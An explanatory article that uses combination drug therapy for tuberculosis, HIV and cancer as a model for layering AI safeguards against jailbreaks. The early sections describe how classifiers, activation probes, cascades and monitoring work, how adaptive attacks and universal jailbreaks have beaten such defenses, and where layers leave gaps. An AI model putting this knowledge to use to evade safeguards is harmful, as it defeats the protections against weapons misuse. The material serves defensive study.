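# Combination therapy as a model for layered defenses against AI jailbreaks and misuse

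## What are drug combinations and layered AI safeguards?

Combination therapy treats one illness with two or more drugs at the same time. It is standard for tuberculosis, HIV and many cancers, where a single drug often stops working because the few bacteria, viruses or tumor cells that survive it multiply. Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, face a similar problem. Some users want dangerous help from a model, and when one phrasing fails they try another. The companies place several safeguards around each model, hoping that if one misses a dangerous request, the next will catch it.

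### Drugs and resistance

An infected lung can contain many millions of bacteria. Each time a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA, occasionally making errors called mutations. Most mutations do not help the cell, but sometimes one lets it survive a drug, for instance by changing the shape of the protein the drug attaches to. When a patient takes that drug, the ordinary cells die and the mutated cell's descendants replace them. Biologists call this process selection, and they call the result, a population the drug no longer controls, resistance.

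Doctors have many reasons to combine drugs rather than use one alone (monotherapy), and most have little to do with resistance. *Combination antimicrobial therapy to manage resistance* (Woods and Read, 2023) lists eight. When doctors don't yet know which organism is making a patient ill, as often happens in sepsis, they may use several drugs to cover the possibilities. Two drugs may kill a microbe faster than either alone, or allow a lower dose of a toxic one. Sometimes the second drug only slows the body's removal of the first, as ritonavir does for the HIV drug atazanavir.

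Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with drug combinations to prevent resistance, and this has worked. Woods and Read give two likely reasons. A combination that suppresses the pathogen more effectively leaves fewer copies that could mutate, and the pathogen may need several mutations at once to escape. Doctors rarely combine drugs to prevent resistance in typical bacterial infections, because resistance seldom emerges during treatment and one drug is usually enough. Combined drugs can also weaken one another's action, which pharmacologists call antagonism, and using more drugs makes treatment more expensive, harder to administer and more likely to cause adverse reactions.

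Adding drugs is therefore no guarantee of anything. A good combination against resistance meets three conditions:

- Independent mechanisms: no single change in the pathogen defeats more than one of the drugs (where one change does, doctors speak of cross-resistance).
- Simultaneous application: all the drugs act on the same pathogens at the same time.
- Adherence: the patient takes every drug at every dose.

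When any of these fails, some of the pathogens may face only one working drug, or none.

### Safeguards around a model

Misuse here means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, such as by breaking into a computer network or working toward a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain, because someone who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each question.

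The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes safeguards that change the model itself from safeguards in the system around it. Refusal training changes the model. Developers show it examples of declining harmful requests, or reward it for declining them, until it usually does so. The Forum points out that this changes the model's behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place, so anyone who can train the model further can undo the refusal training.

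Classifiers, also called guard models, are separate AI models, usually smaller than the one they protect, that judge whether a piece of text is harmful. An input classifier judges only the user's prompt, and an output classifier judges only the response. A response can look harmless on its own, so an exchange classifier judges the response together with its prompt.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people try to break both an older system with separate input and output classifiers and a newer one with a single exchange classifier. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer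 one, or about half the rate. The second rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, and the systems protected different Claude models, though the team thinks the difference in models had little effect.

A probe is a classifier of another kind. It reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest version is linear: it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm,

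p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the guarded model has already computed the activations, the extra work is tiny. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

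Finally, monitoring is the review of usage across many requests and accounts, usually after the model has responded. A model's stack is all of these safeguards together.

### One request through the stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon and words the request to look like something else. Developers arrange their layers differently and few use every kind, but a system that had them all would apply them in roughly the following order.

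The input classifier comes first. It checks only the prompt, and it can block the request before the model responds. If a harmful request is disguised well enough, it reaches the model.

Next, the model processes the prompt along with the earlier conversation. Its refusal training takes effect at this stage, so it can decline the request or answer only the harmless part. The threshold for refusal can vary by user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, reports that accounts the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of computer-security requests.

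In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe reads the model's activations throughout the exchange and produces a running score. If the score is high, the system sends the exchange to a slower and more capable exchange classifier, an arrangement known as a cascade. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If it is too high, the system cuts the answer off. The exchange classifier checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, so the cut can come partway through, and the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen.

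Once the whole answer has reached the user, monitoring is the only layer left. It cannot take the answer back, but it covers the rest of the user's activity, which no other layer does. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of someone who gathers information for a bioweapon bit by bit, with no single prompt alarming enough to trigger a filter. If monitoring detects this pattern, the developer can close the account or fix the weakness that let the answer through. But a legitimate researcher's activity may look much the same.

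An attack gets past the blocking layers only if every layer misses it. The joint miss rate is the share of attacks that all the layers miss. Researchers estimate it by running the same attacks against each layer and comparing which ones get through.

The opposite error is the false refusal, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request or the model declines one. False refusals are the closest equivalent to a drug's side effects, and they limit how strict each layer can be. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say made them hard to deploy. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their cascade flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The probe in the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which shows how much more a first layer can flag when a later layer makes the final decision. OpenAI expected the safeguards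 on Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work.

### How developers measure a safeguard

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets harmful help. The rate depends on what counts as harmful help. Cunningham and colleagues grade each response against criteria specific to the question and count it as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's response would.

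The attack success rate depends even more on who is attacking. A static attack uses the same fixed set of prompts on every model tested. On its set of computer-security jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the attack success rate against Astra's refusal training was 8.5% or less. Such comparisons can make a newer model look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the prompts in its fixed tests came from attacker models told to jailbreak earlier models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. It also stresses that its jailbreak tests cover the model alone, without the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the stack.

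An adaptive attack changes in response to the defense. The attacker sees a refusal, revises the prompt and tries again. In OpenAI's adaptive tests, the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much stricter than averaging the results across attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

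Many defenses have done well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past defenses whose originally reported attack success rates were near zero. For this reason, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from attackers who know which defense they face.

Another way to measure a defense is by how much effort it takes to break. Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, asks how hard a jailbreak would be, because enough difficulty deters many people. He doesn't claim that the company's classifiers are unbreakable. By this measure, the cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But the result depends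 on who does the testing. Participants in Anthropic's paid testing program had also found no universal jailbreak for a previous version of the cascade, but experts working outside the program then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Defense in depth and the drug comparison

People who write about security usually argue for layers by appealing to "defense in depth", a phrase with military origins, and seldom by analogy with medicine. In a passage quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for layering safeguards "so that if one safeguard fails, other safeguards may still prevent harm". An earlier update to that report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described developers as adopting the strategy across training, deployment and later monitoring.

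Layered defenses are usually illustrated with the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. Each defense is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces such a diagram from the International AI Safety Report.

How well layered defenses work depends on whether their holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that redundancy among alignment techniques, the methods meant to keep AI systems themselves from causing harm, helps only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. The Swiss cheese model can represent this, but it has no natural place for an opponent who looks for the holes, tries again after each failure and keeps whatever worked. Medicine has long experience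 with a closer parallel, pathogens that change under treatment, and with deciding which drugs to combine and how to give them. The two fields correspond roughly as follows.

| Combination therapy | AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Drug | Safeguard |
| Regimen of several drugs | Stack |
| Mutation | Altered prompt |
| Selection of resistant cells | Attacker keeps the prompts that work |
| Cross-resistance | One alteration that gets past several safeguards |
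| Missed dose | Unguarded route to the model |
| Side effect | False refusal |

The analogy fits some rows better than others. For example, mutations arise independently of the drug, whereas an attacker can use a refusal to choose the next prompt.

Other writers have compared AI safety with medicine for different purposes. The closest comparison comes from Failure First, an AI safety research project, which borrows the idea of polypharmacy, the harm that can come from taking many drugs at once. Among n drugs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so five drugs make ten pairs and ten drugs make 45. The project suggests that safeguards may interact in the same way, and that beyond some number, adding another makes a system less safe. It presents this as a hypothesis, concedes that its examples do not test it directly, and proposes an experiment that could refute it. It is concerned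 with the side effects of combining safeguards, whereas the comparison in the table concerns escape from treatment. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, discusses resistance, which Fleming warned about in his 1945 Nobel lecture, but as a case study in acting on an early warning. Combination therapy offers a way of reasoning about AI safeguards, but no established theory supports its use as a model for them.

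## Why do several drugs together slow the evolution of resistance?

An infection escapes treatment when a resistant cell exists and survives long enough to start a growing population. Combining drugs makes both less likely, because the drugs leave fewer cells to mutate and a cell that resists one drug still has to survive the others. But the drugs cannot prevent resistance mutations that happened before the first dose, and large infections usually contain some.

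### Mutants that arise during treatment

Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, put both effects into one mathematical model. Their bacteria divide at a rate λ and die at a rate μ, and the drugs raise μ, lower λ or do both until the population shrinks. Each division has a small probability u of producing a resistant cell. A population that starts with N sensitive bacteria produces on average about

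M = uλN / (μ − λ)

resistant mutants before it dies out. Some of these mutants come to nothing, because a lone cell can die by chance before it divides and because the treatment may still harm it. If each mutant has a probability p of founding a lasting population, treatment succeeds with a probability of roughly e^(−pM).

Suppose that 100 million bacteria divide 0.7 times an hour and die at twice that rate, and that one division in a million produces a resistant cell. The formula gives 100 mutants. If each has a 1% chance of taking hold, treatment succeeds 37% of the time. If the death rate is instead three times the division rate, the number of mutants halves and the success rate rises to 61%. If the number of mutants stays at 100 but each one's chance of taking hold falls to 0.1%, the success rate rises to 90%.

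In the model, a second drug mainly lowers p, the chance that a resistant mutant takes hold. Nyhoegen and colleagues compared a single drug with a combination of two, each at half the single drug's dose. A resistance mutation makes a cell 28 times less sensitive to one drug, so the mutant can often grow under that drug alone. Under the combination, it still faces a half dose of the other drug. About the same number of single mutants appeared under both treatments, but each was much less likely to take hold under the combination, and cells with both mutations were rare.

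The choice of drugs also affects how many mutants appear. Bacteriostatic drugs keep M low by stopping bacteria from dividing, since mutations arise at division, while bactericidal drugs keep p low by killing bacteria. When the team compared drugs that slowed growth equally, the best or nearly the best pair was always a bacteriostatic drug with a bactericidal one that also kills resting cells. Pairing a bacteriostatic drug with one that kills only dividing cells usually worked worst, because the first drug leaves the second fewer dividing cells to kill, but it still worked better than the best single drug.

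### Mutants present before treatment

In the 1940s, doctors treating tuberculosis learned that some of the bacteria are already resistant when treatment starts. Marjorie Pyle measured the resistant share in sputum from patients taking streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against the disease. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) reports that this share could rise from 1 bacterium in 88,750 at the start of treatment to 1 in 367 five weeks later.

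In *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (1950), a report to a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council, Bignall, Clegg and colleagues inferred that bacteria mutate to resistance at a low, steady rate even without streptomycin. The drug then selects for the mutants.

Adding a second drug can make it much less likely that an infection already contains a cell that resists the whole treatment. Suppose an infection contains 100 million cells, and one in a million resists drug A. Then the patient has about 10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 100 resistant cells before treatment begins, and drug A alone will probably fail. If one cell in a million resists drug B, and the two mutations arise independently, then one cell in 10¹² resists both drugs. The expected number of such cells is 10⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁴, so only about one patient in 10,000 has one.

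Kerantzas and Jacobs make a similar calculation for tuberculosis. They use a resistance rate of 1 in 10⁵ for each drug, which gives 1 in 10¹⁵ for three drugs. They estimate that severe cases involve 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ bacteria. The table shows the expected number of cells that resist every drug in the regimen, first for the simple example and then for the largest tuberculosis infections.

| Drugs in the regimen | 10⁸ cells, 1 in 10⁶ resistant to each drug | 10¹⁰ cells, 1 in 10⁵ resistant to each drug |
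|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100,000 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Three | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 |

Two drugs are enough in the simple example but not in the largest tuberculosis infections, because a typical patient with one would already have about one bacterium that resists both drugs.

Bacteria can also acquire the two mutations one after the other. Under drug A alone, the 100 resistant cells survive and multiply. By the time they number 10⁸ again, about 100 of them also resist drug B, so switching to B comes too late. If the patient takes both drugs from the start, and both reach the same cells at the same time, B kills the A-resistant cells before there are enough of them to make a second mutation likely. If each of the 100 divides once before it dies, and one division in a million produces resistance to B, the chance of a doubly resistant descendant is about one in 10,000.

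The calculation depends on its assumptions, especially that resistance to each drug arises independently. Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues (2026) apply it to tumors in *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* and conclude that a cell resistant to two drugs may not exist even in a large metastatic cancer. Their example is pertuzumab and trastuzumab, which attach to different parts of the same protein. Yet they also report that cancers treated with these two drugs and chemotherapy typically start growing again after about 18 months. Multiplying the two rates greatly underestimates the risk of resistance if one change can defeat both drugs (cross-resistance), if the cells mutate unusually fast, or if they can adapt without mutating.

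### Trials in tuberculosis and HIV

In 1947 the Medical Research Council began a randomized trial of streptomycin in young people with severe tuberculosis in both lungs. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004), written by one of the trial's physicians, reports that 55 patients received the drug with bed rest and 52 had bed rest alone. In the first six months, four patients in the streptomycin group and 15 in the other group died. In the next six months, eight died in the streptomycin group and nine in the other.

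Many patients improved on streptomycin and then worsened as their bacteria became resistant, and the council cut treatment from six months to four. Resistance may not explain all the later deaths, since the patients had stopped taking the drug by then. But resistance was very common. Bignall and colleagues count resistant strains in 35 of 41 patients, usually within two months. Kerantzas and Jacobs give a much lower figure for the same trial, 20%, but the earlier count comes from physicians who reported directly to the council's committee.

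The council's researchers first tried changing the streptomycin schedule, hoping that resistant bacteria would die out during breaks in treatment. They randomly assigned 45 patients to four schedules, two of which alternated weeks or months of the drug with equal periods of rest. None of the schedules delayed resistance, and resistant strains appeared in 39 patients. Of the other six, one died and five stopped having detectable bacteria in their sputum before resistance could appear.

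Adding a second drug made resistance much less common. Doctors in Sweden were already using a synthetic drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), against tuberculosis. The history *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015) describes how, in 1948, the council recruited patients with the same form of the disease from 11 hospital centers and gave them streptomycin, PAS or both. After 120 days, according to Kerantzas and Jacobs, 70% of the patients on streptomycin alone had streptomycin-resistant bacteria, compared with at most 9% of those on both drugs.

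The dose of the second drug mattered too. In a follow-up trial, all the patients took streptomycin, with some taking 5 grams of PAS a day and others 20 grams. The smaller dose was enough to treat the illness, but after five months 41% of the patients taking it had streptomycin-resistant bacteria, compared with 7% of those on the larger dose. A likely reason is that PAS alone has to control the streptomycin-resistant mutants, which takes a larger dose than improving the patient's condition.

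British doctors were using the two drugs together routinely by the end of 1951. When isoniazid arrived in 1952, it seemed a much better drug because it was cheap, effective and easy to take as a tablet. But when doctors gave it alone, resistance developed in 70% of cases within three months. In 1953 the council's committee advised doctors never to prescribe any of the three drugs by itself.

Doctors considered the combination of streptomycin, PAS and isoniazid the first curative regimen for tuberculosis. In some groups of patients treated for one to two years, as few as 4% relapsed. Kerantzas and Jacobs give another reason the third drug helped. For each drug, about 1% to 3% of patients had a strain that was resistant before treatment. On two drugs, such a patient could be left with only one that worked, but on three the patient still had two.

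Doctors also moved to combinations of three drugs for HIV in 1996 and 1997. *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance* (Angst, Tepekule and colleagues, 2021) lists HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as diseases in which combinations have sharply reduced treatment failure from resistance.

The evidence is weaker for infections that patients catch in hospitals. Angst and colleagues discuss two reviews of randomized trials that compared one common antibiotic with a pair. Both reviews found that the pair did no better at preventing resistance from emerging. A later review of 29 studies also found no general effect, but most of those trials were too small to detect one, according to Nyhoegen and colleagues.

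### A laboratory model of a hospital

A clinical trial can compare only a few ways of using drugs. To test more, Angst and colleagues built an imitation hospital in which each patient was a small well in a plastic plate. Wells for uninfected patients held plain growth medium, and wells for infected patients held medium with the bacterium *E. coli*.

Every day a robot transferred a little liquid from each well to a fresh plate containing the next dose of drugs. It also replaced a random fifth of the simulated patients with new admissions, most of them infected, and carried bacteria between wells to imitate the spread of infection. The bacteria mutated about 100 times as fast as normal, which made resistance likely to appear during the experiment.

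The drugs were streptomycin, which stops bacteria from making proteins, and nalidixic acid, which blocks an enzyme they need to copy their DNA. The team chose them partly because earlier work had found that adapting to one did not protect *E. coli* from the other. For 40 days it compared six strategies, each in four hospitals of 94 patients:

- no treatment
- streptomycin alone
- nalidixic acid alone
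- both drugs together
- cycling, which switched every patient from one drug to the other every two days
- mixing, which gave each patient one of the two drugs at random each day

At first the hospitals admitted no patients with resistant bacteria. The combination cleared the infections throughout the 40 days, and bacteria resistant to both drugs never spread. Cycling and mixing gave similar results, which were better than those of either drug alone but clearly worse than those of the combination. In both, each patient received only one drug at a time, so bacteria resistant to that drug could grow until the next change.

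The combination also delivered twice as much total drug as the other treatments, which might have explained its success. In the main experiment, each drug was at twice its minimum inhibitory concentration, the lowest concentration that stops ordinary bacteria from growing. So the team also tested the combination at lower doses. With each drug at its minimum inhibitory concentration, the total matched that of a single-drug treatment in the main experiment, and still no doubly resistant bacteria emerged over five daily transfers. At still lower doses, bacteria with slight resistance to both drugs did appear, but even sensitive bacteria can grow at those doses.

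Angst and colleagues had expected some double resistance because they knew of a pair of mutations that together protect *E. coli* from both drugs while barely slowing its growth. Most of the mutations that arose in the experiment were different, and the team suggests that some of them may be harmful or even lethal when they occur together in a cell. If so, the drug combination worked partly because of the particular drugs used, and another pair of drugs might work less well. The experiment also left out plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can carry resistance genes from one bacterium to another.

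The team then varied how many newly admitted patients carried resistant bacteria. When 22% carried bacteria resistant to one drug or the other, the combination still did best. But when another 5% carried bacteria resistant to both, the combination was no longer significantly better than cycling or mixing, and double resistance became common under every strategy. The combination could stop double resistance from evolving but could not control bacteria that already had it.

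### Why each further drug adds less

In the simple example, there are 100 resistant cells (first row of the earlier table), so a single drug fails for almost everyone. Adding a second drug cuts the risk that a patient has a cell resistant to both to about 1 in 10,000. A third drug can then help at most that one patient in 10,000, and a fourth has almost nothing left to prevent. The third drug matters much more in severe tuberculosis, where bacteria resistant to two drugs may well be present.

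Nyhoegen and colleagues found the same pattern when they modeled combinations of up to seven drugs, again dividing a fixed total dose equally among them. Three or four drugs were useful when mutations were frequent. Otherwise, each drug beyond the second usually added little, and sometimes a larger combination did worse than a smaller one.

Whether a larger combination does worse depends on how quickly a drug loses its effect as the dose falls. A dose-response curve shows the effect at each dose. In the model, at low doses, a drug's killing rate is roughly proportional to c^κ, where c is the dose and κ, called the Hill coefficient, measures how steep the curve is. Suppose that n similar drugs act on different targets and their killing rates add up. If each gets an equal share of the total dose, together they kill at about

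n × (1/n)^κ = n^(1−κ)

times the rate of one drug at the full dose. If κ is 1, splitting the dose changes nothing. If κ is 0.5, four drugs kill twice as fast as one. But if κ is 2, the curve is steep: two drugs kill half as fast as one, and four kill a quarter as fast.

A combination of steep drugs can therefore fail against ordinary, sensitive bacteria at a total dose that would be just enough of a single drug. Nyhoegen and colleagues cite experiments by Russ and Kishony in which such combinations needed a higher total dose to stop bacterial growth.

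At much higher doses, two steep drugs in the model could also do worse than one if mutations were frequent. Bacteria resistant to both drugs were then common, and half doses of the two drugs controlled them less well than a full dose of one controlled the bacteria resistant to it. Adding a third drug helped a great deal because bacteria with all three mutations were still rare.

These exceptions covered limited ranges of dose. They did not occur when the drugs acted on the same target, so that part of one drug's dose could replace part of the other's without changing the effect. In most of the comparisons, two drugs did better than one. The disadvantage for drugs with steep dose-response curves comes from dividing a fixed total dose among them. A doctor can avoid it by giving each drug at full strength, but side effects often make that unsafe, so the best number of drugs depends partly on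 how much treatment the patient can tolerate.

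## When does a drug combination fail?

If resistance to each of two drugs occurs at a rate of one in a million, resistance to both occurs at a rate of one in a trillion only if no single mutation defeats both drugs. The benefit of combining drugs also shrinks or disappears if they act at different times, or if the patient takes only some of them. Researchers have studied such failures in tumors, bacteria, viruses, and moths that feed on genetically modified broccoli.

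### Cross-resistance

Many cells have efflux pumps, proteins in the cell membrane that push foreign chemicals back out. A mutation that makes a cell build more of one pump lowers the concentration inside the cell of every drug that pump can carry, so it can protect the cell from two drugs with different targets. Soyano and colleagues point out that combining two drugs brings no evolutionary advantage if one pump expels both.

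Let N be the number of cells in an infection, a and b the shares that resist each drug separately, and c the share with one mutation that defeats both. The expected number of cells that resist the whole treatment is roughly

N(ab + c).

In the earlier example, N was 10⁸ and a and b were each 10⁻⁶, so separate mutations produced 10⁻⁴ doubly resistant cells per patient. If c is 10⁻⁸, the shared mutation adds one cell per patient, which is 10,000 times as many. Even if c were 10⁻¹², a million times rarer than resistance to either drug, the shared mutation would double the risk. Adding a third drug that the same mutation defeats shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so it doesn't reduce the risk from the shared mutation.

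Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, estimated how a shared mutation would affect cancer patients. They measured how 68 tumors in 20 melanoma patients responded to the drug vemurafenib. They used these data and earlier studies to build a model in which a cancer cell divides about once a week and any given mutation arises about once in a billion divisions. They assumed that 50 different mutations could defeat each drug.

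For a tumor of a billion cells, their formula gives an average of about 0.16 cells resistant to both drugs at the start of treatment. If one additional mutation can defeat both drugs by itself, the average rises to about 250. Some tumors still have no such cells, because mutants often die out by chance. On average, one surviving lineage with the shared mutation arises before treatment and another 1/3 during treatment, so the chance that none arises and treatment eradicates the tumor is e^(−4/3), or about 26%. If no single mutation can defeat both drugs, the chance of eradication is 99.9%.

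Patients with advanced cancer usually have several tumors, and a cure requires eliminating all of them. The team counted the visible tumors in 22 patients with pancreatic, colorectal or skin cancer and calculated how likely treatment was to fail. The table shows the patients with the most and the fewest cancer cells, and one in between.

| Cancer cells in the patient | One drug | Two drugs, one shared mutation possible | Two drugs, no shared mutation |
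|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 100% | 100% | 28.3% |
| 54 billion | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| 850 million | 100% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

In the model, a third drug did not save these patients if one mutation could make cells resistant to all three. Their outcomes improved little even if resistance slowed a cell's growth by up to 10%. Faster cell division made treatment more likely to fail. If cells divided daily, two drugs would fail in 37% of the patients even if no single mutation made cells resistant to both.

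The model shows how much one shared mutation would matter, but not whether such a mutation exists for a particular set of drugs. In *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019) looked for shared resistance to the drugs in R-CHOP, a combination that often cures diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, an aggressive cancer of the immune system. Its five drugs work in different ways. Rituximab is an antibody that attaches to the cancer cells, cyclophosphamide damages their DNA, doxorubicin interferes with an enzyme that untangles DNA, vincristine disrupts cell division, and prednisone is a steroid.

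The team used a chemical to cause mutations in lymphoma cells and labeled a million of them with DNA barcodes, short sequences that identify each cell's descendants. It then divided the descendants among separate cultures, treated each culture with one drug and recorded which barcodes became at least ten times as common. Treating the cells with all the drugs at once would have been less informative, since a cell can survive a mixture by resisting only some of the drugs in it.

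For each of the four drugs that killed cells in culture, between 2,000 and 13,000 clones (families of cells with the same barcode) were resistant. Only 30 to 300 resisted any particular pair, at most 10 resisted any three, and none resisted all four. The team used the active form of the fifth drug, prednisone, which only slowed the cells' growth in culture.

Palmer and colleagues express the overlap as a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that double resistance occurs at the rate predicted by multiplying the two separate rates. A score of 1 means that the overlap is as large as those rates allow. If the rates are equal, every clone resistant to one drug also resists the other. The average score for R-CHOP was 0.016. As a check, the team compared two experiments that used vincristine alone, at different concentrations, and got 0.69.

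A low score is less reassuring when resistance is rare, because even a small overlap can then produce far more doubly resistant cells than independence would. If one cell in a million resists each drug, the rate of double resistance is 10⁻¹² if resistance is independent and 10⁻⁶ if the same cells resist both drugs. The score is the weight on the second rate, so a score of 0.016 would put double resistance at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. That is one or two cells among 10⁸, compared with 0.0001 under independence. Roughly 0.2% to 1% of the clones tested resisted each drug, so the experiment cannot show whether the score would stay the same when resistance is as rare as one in a million.

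To find genes that could cause cross-resistance, the team also turned genes down or up one at a time. Turning down a single gene never protected cells from all four drugs tested, although turning down any one of four genes gave some protection from three. Turning up any one of four genes protected cells from all three drugs tested. Two of these genes help cells make glutathione, a molecule that neutralizes toxic chemicals. Extra copies of one well-known efflux pump protected cells from doxorubicin and vincristine but not from cyclophosphamide, so a regimen can still work when two of its drugs share a weakness that a third lacks.

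The drugs in R-CHOP did not strengthen one another. Cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin even weakened vincristine, perhaps because they stop cells from reaching the stage of division at which vincristine kills them. The combination's success in patients therefore probably comes more from using drugs that each work well alone and share few resistance mechanisms.

### One drug after another

Oncologists often prescribe a second targeted drug only after the cancer has returned. In the model of Bozic and colleagues, this approach always failed for a tumor of a billion cells, even when no single mutation could defeat both drugs. The second drug came too late, as it did in the earlier example of bacteria switched from one drug to another. When one mutation could defeat both drugs, giving them together from the start still cured about a quarter of tumors, compared with none when they were given in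 sequence.

Adding the second drug while continuing the first makes little difference, because the first no longer harms most of the surviving cells and the second is effectively working alone. Doctors who treat tuberculosis and HIV therefore avoid adding a single drug to a failing regimen. They usually change several drugs at once, choosing ones that still work against the patient's strain.

Switching drugs before the cancer returns can work much better, as Dabi, Brown and colleagues found in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* (2026). They simulated populations of about a million cancer cells and switched drugs at various times. The best time to switch was usually near the population's lowest point. If no cell resisted the second drug at the best time, the population died out in 99% of simulations. If more than one cell in 1,000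 resisted it, the population never died out.

When no mutation made cells resistant to both drugs, the combination did better than even the best-timed sequence, even when each drug killed as few as 45% of sensitive cells per generation in the combination, compared with 90% in the sequence. The sequence did better when one resistance mutation in ten gave substantial protection from both drugs. In one comparison, such a mutation gave half the protection of an ordinary one, and each drug was half as strong in the combination as in the sequence. The combination eliminated the cancer in 10% of simulations and the sequence in 63%.

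Giving the drugs in sequence worked better than combining them because of competition between mutants. Under the first drug alone, cells that fully resist it outgrow cells that partly resist both drugs, and the second drug can then kill the fully resistant cells. Under the combination, the partly resistant cells have no such competitors, so they spread. As the mutation that partly protects against both drugs became nearly as protective as an ordinary resistance mutation, both strategies usually failed.

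These results are compatible with those of Bozic and colleagues, who delayed the second drug until the tumor had returned to its original size and assumed that the shared mutation fully protected cells from both drugs. But a doctor would find it hard to copy the successful sequence. The tumor's lowest point may become apparent only after the cancer has started to grow again, and the simulated tumors were much smaller than those of most patients.

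A combination can also act almost like a single drug if one of its drugs is much weaker than the other. Dabi and colleagues varied the balance between two drugs while keeping their combined effect on sensitive cells constant. Equal strength worked best even when resistance to one drug arose far more often than resistance to the other. Nyhoegen and colleagues similarly found that splitting the dose evenly was usually a safe choice, though not always ideal.

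### Drugs that last for different times

If a patient misses several doses of a two-drug combination, one drug can wear off before the other. A drug's half-life is the time its concentration takes to fall by half. Two days after the last dose, the concentration of a drug with a half-life of six hours has halved eight times, to 1/256 of its starting level, while a drug with a half-life of two days is still at half. The longer-lasting drug then acts alone until its concentration also drops too low to work.

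Some HIV regimens combine efavirenz, which can remain in the blood for a week or more, with drugs that disappear sooner. When patients had to stop such a regimen, doctors sometimes stopped efavirenz first and continued the other drugs for a while, so that efavirenz would not be left in the blood alone.

A mismatch in how long the drugs stay in the body is not always serious. Standard malaria treatments combine an artemisinin drug, which kills most of the parasites but leaves the body within hours, with a partner drug that can last for weeks. The partner drug then has relatively few parasites left to kill, though it acts alone against any new infection during those weeks. R-CHOP often cures patients even though, according to Palmer and colleagues, rituximab has a half-life of three weeks and the other drugs have half-lives of three days or less.

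### Two-toxin crops beside single-toxin crops

Resistance to a combination can also develop in places where only one of its components is in use. The clearest experiment on this involves Bt crops, which are plants with added genes for insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Some make one toxin and others make two, in the hope that few insects will resist both. Zhao, Cao and colleagues had reported in *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution* that insects evolved resistance more slowly to two-toxin plants than to single-toxin plants.

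In *Concurrent use of transgenic plants expressing a single and two Bacillus thuringiensis genes*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2005) then tested what happens when one-toxin and two-toxin plants grow at the same time. They used a greenhouse population of diamondback moths and broccoli that made one toxin, the other or both. The moths already carried genes for resistance to the two toxins, at frequencies of about 10% and 34%.

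After one- and two-toxin plants had grown together for 24 to 26 generations of moths, neither kind of plant controlled the moths. When the moths had encountered only two-toxin plants, few or none could survive on either kind. The two-toxin plants were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the one-toxin plants growing beside them.

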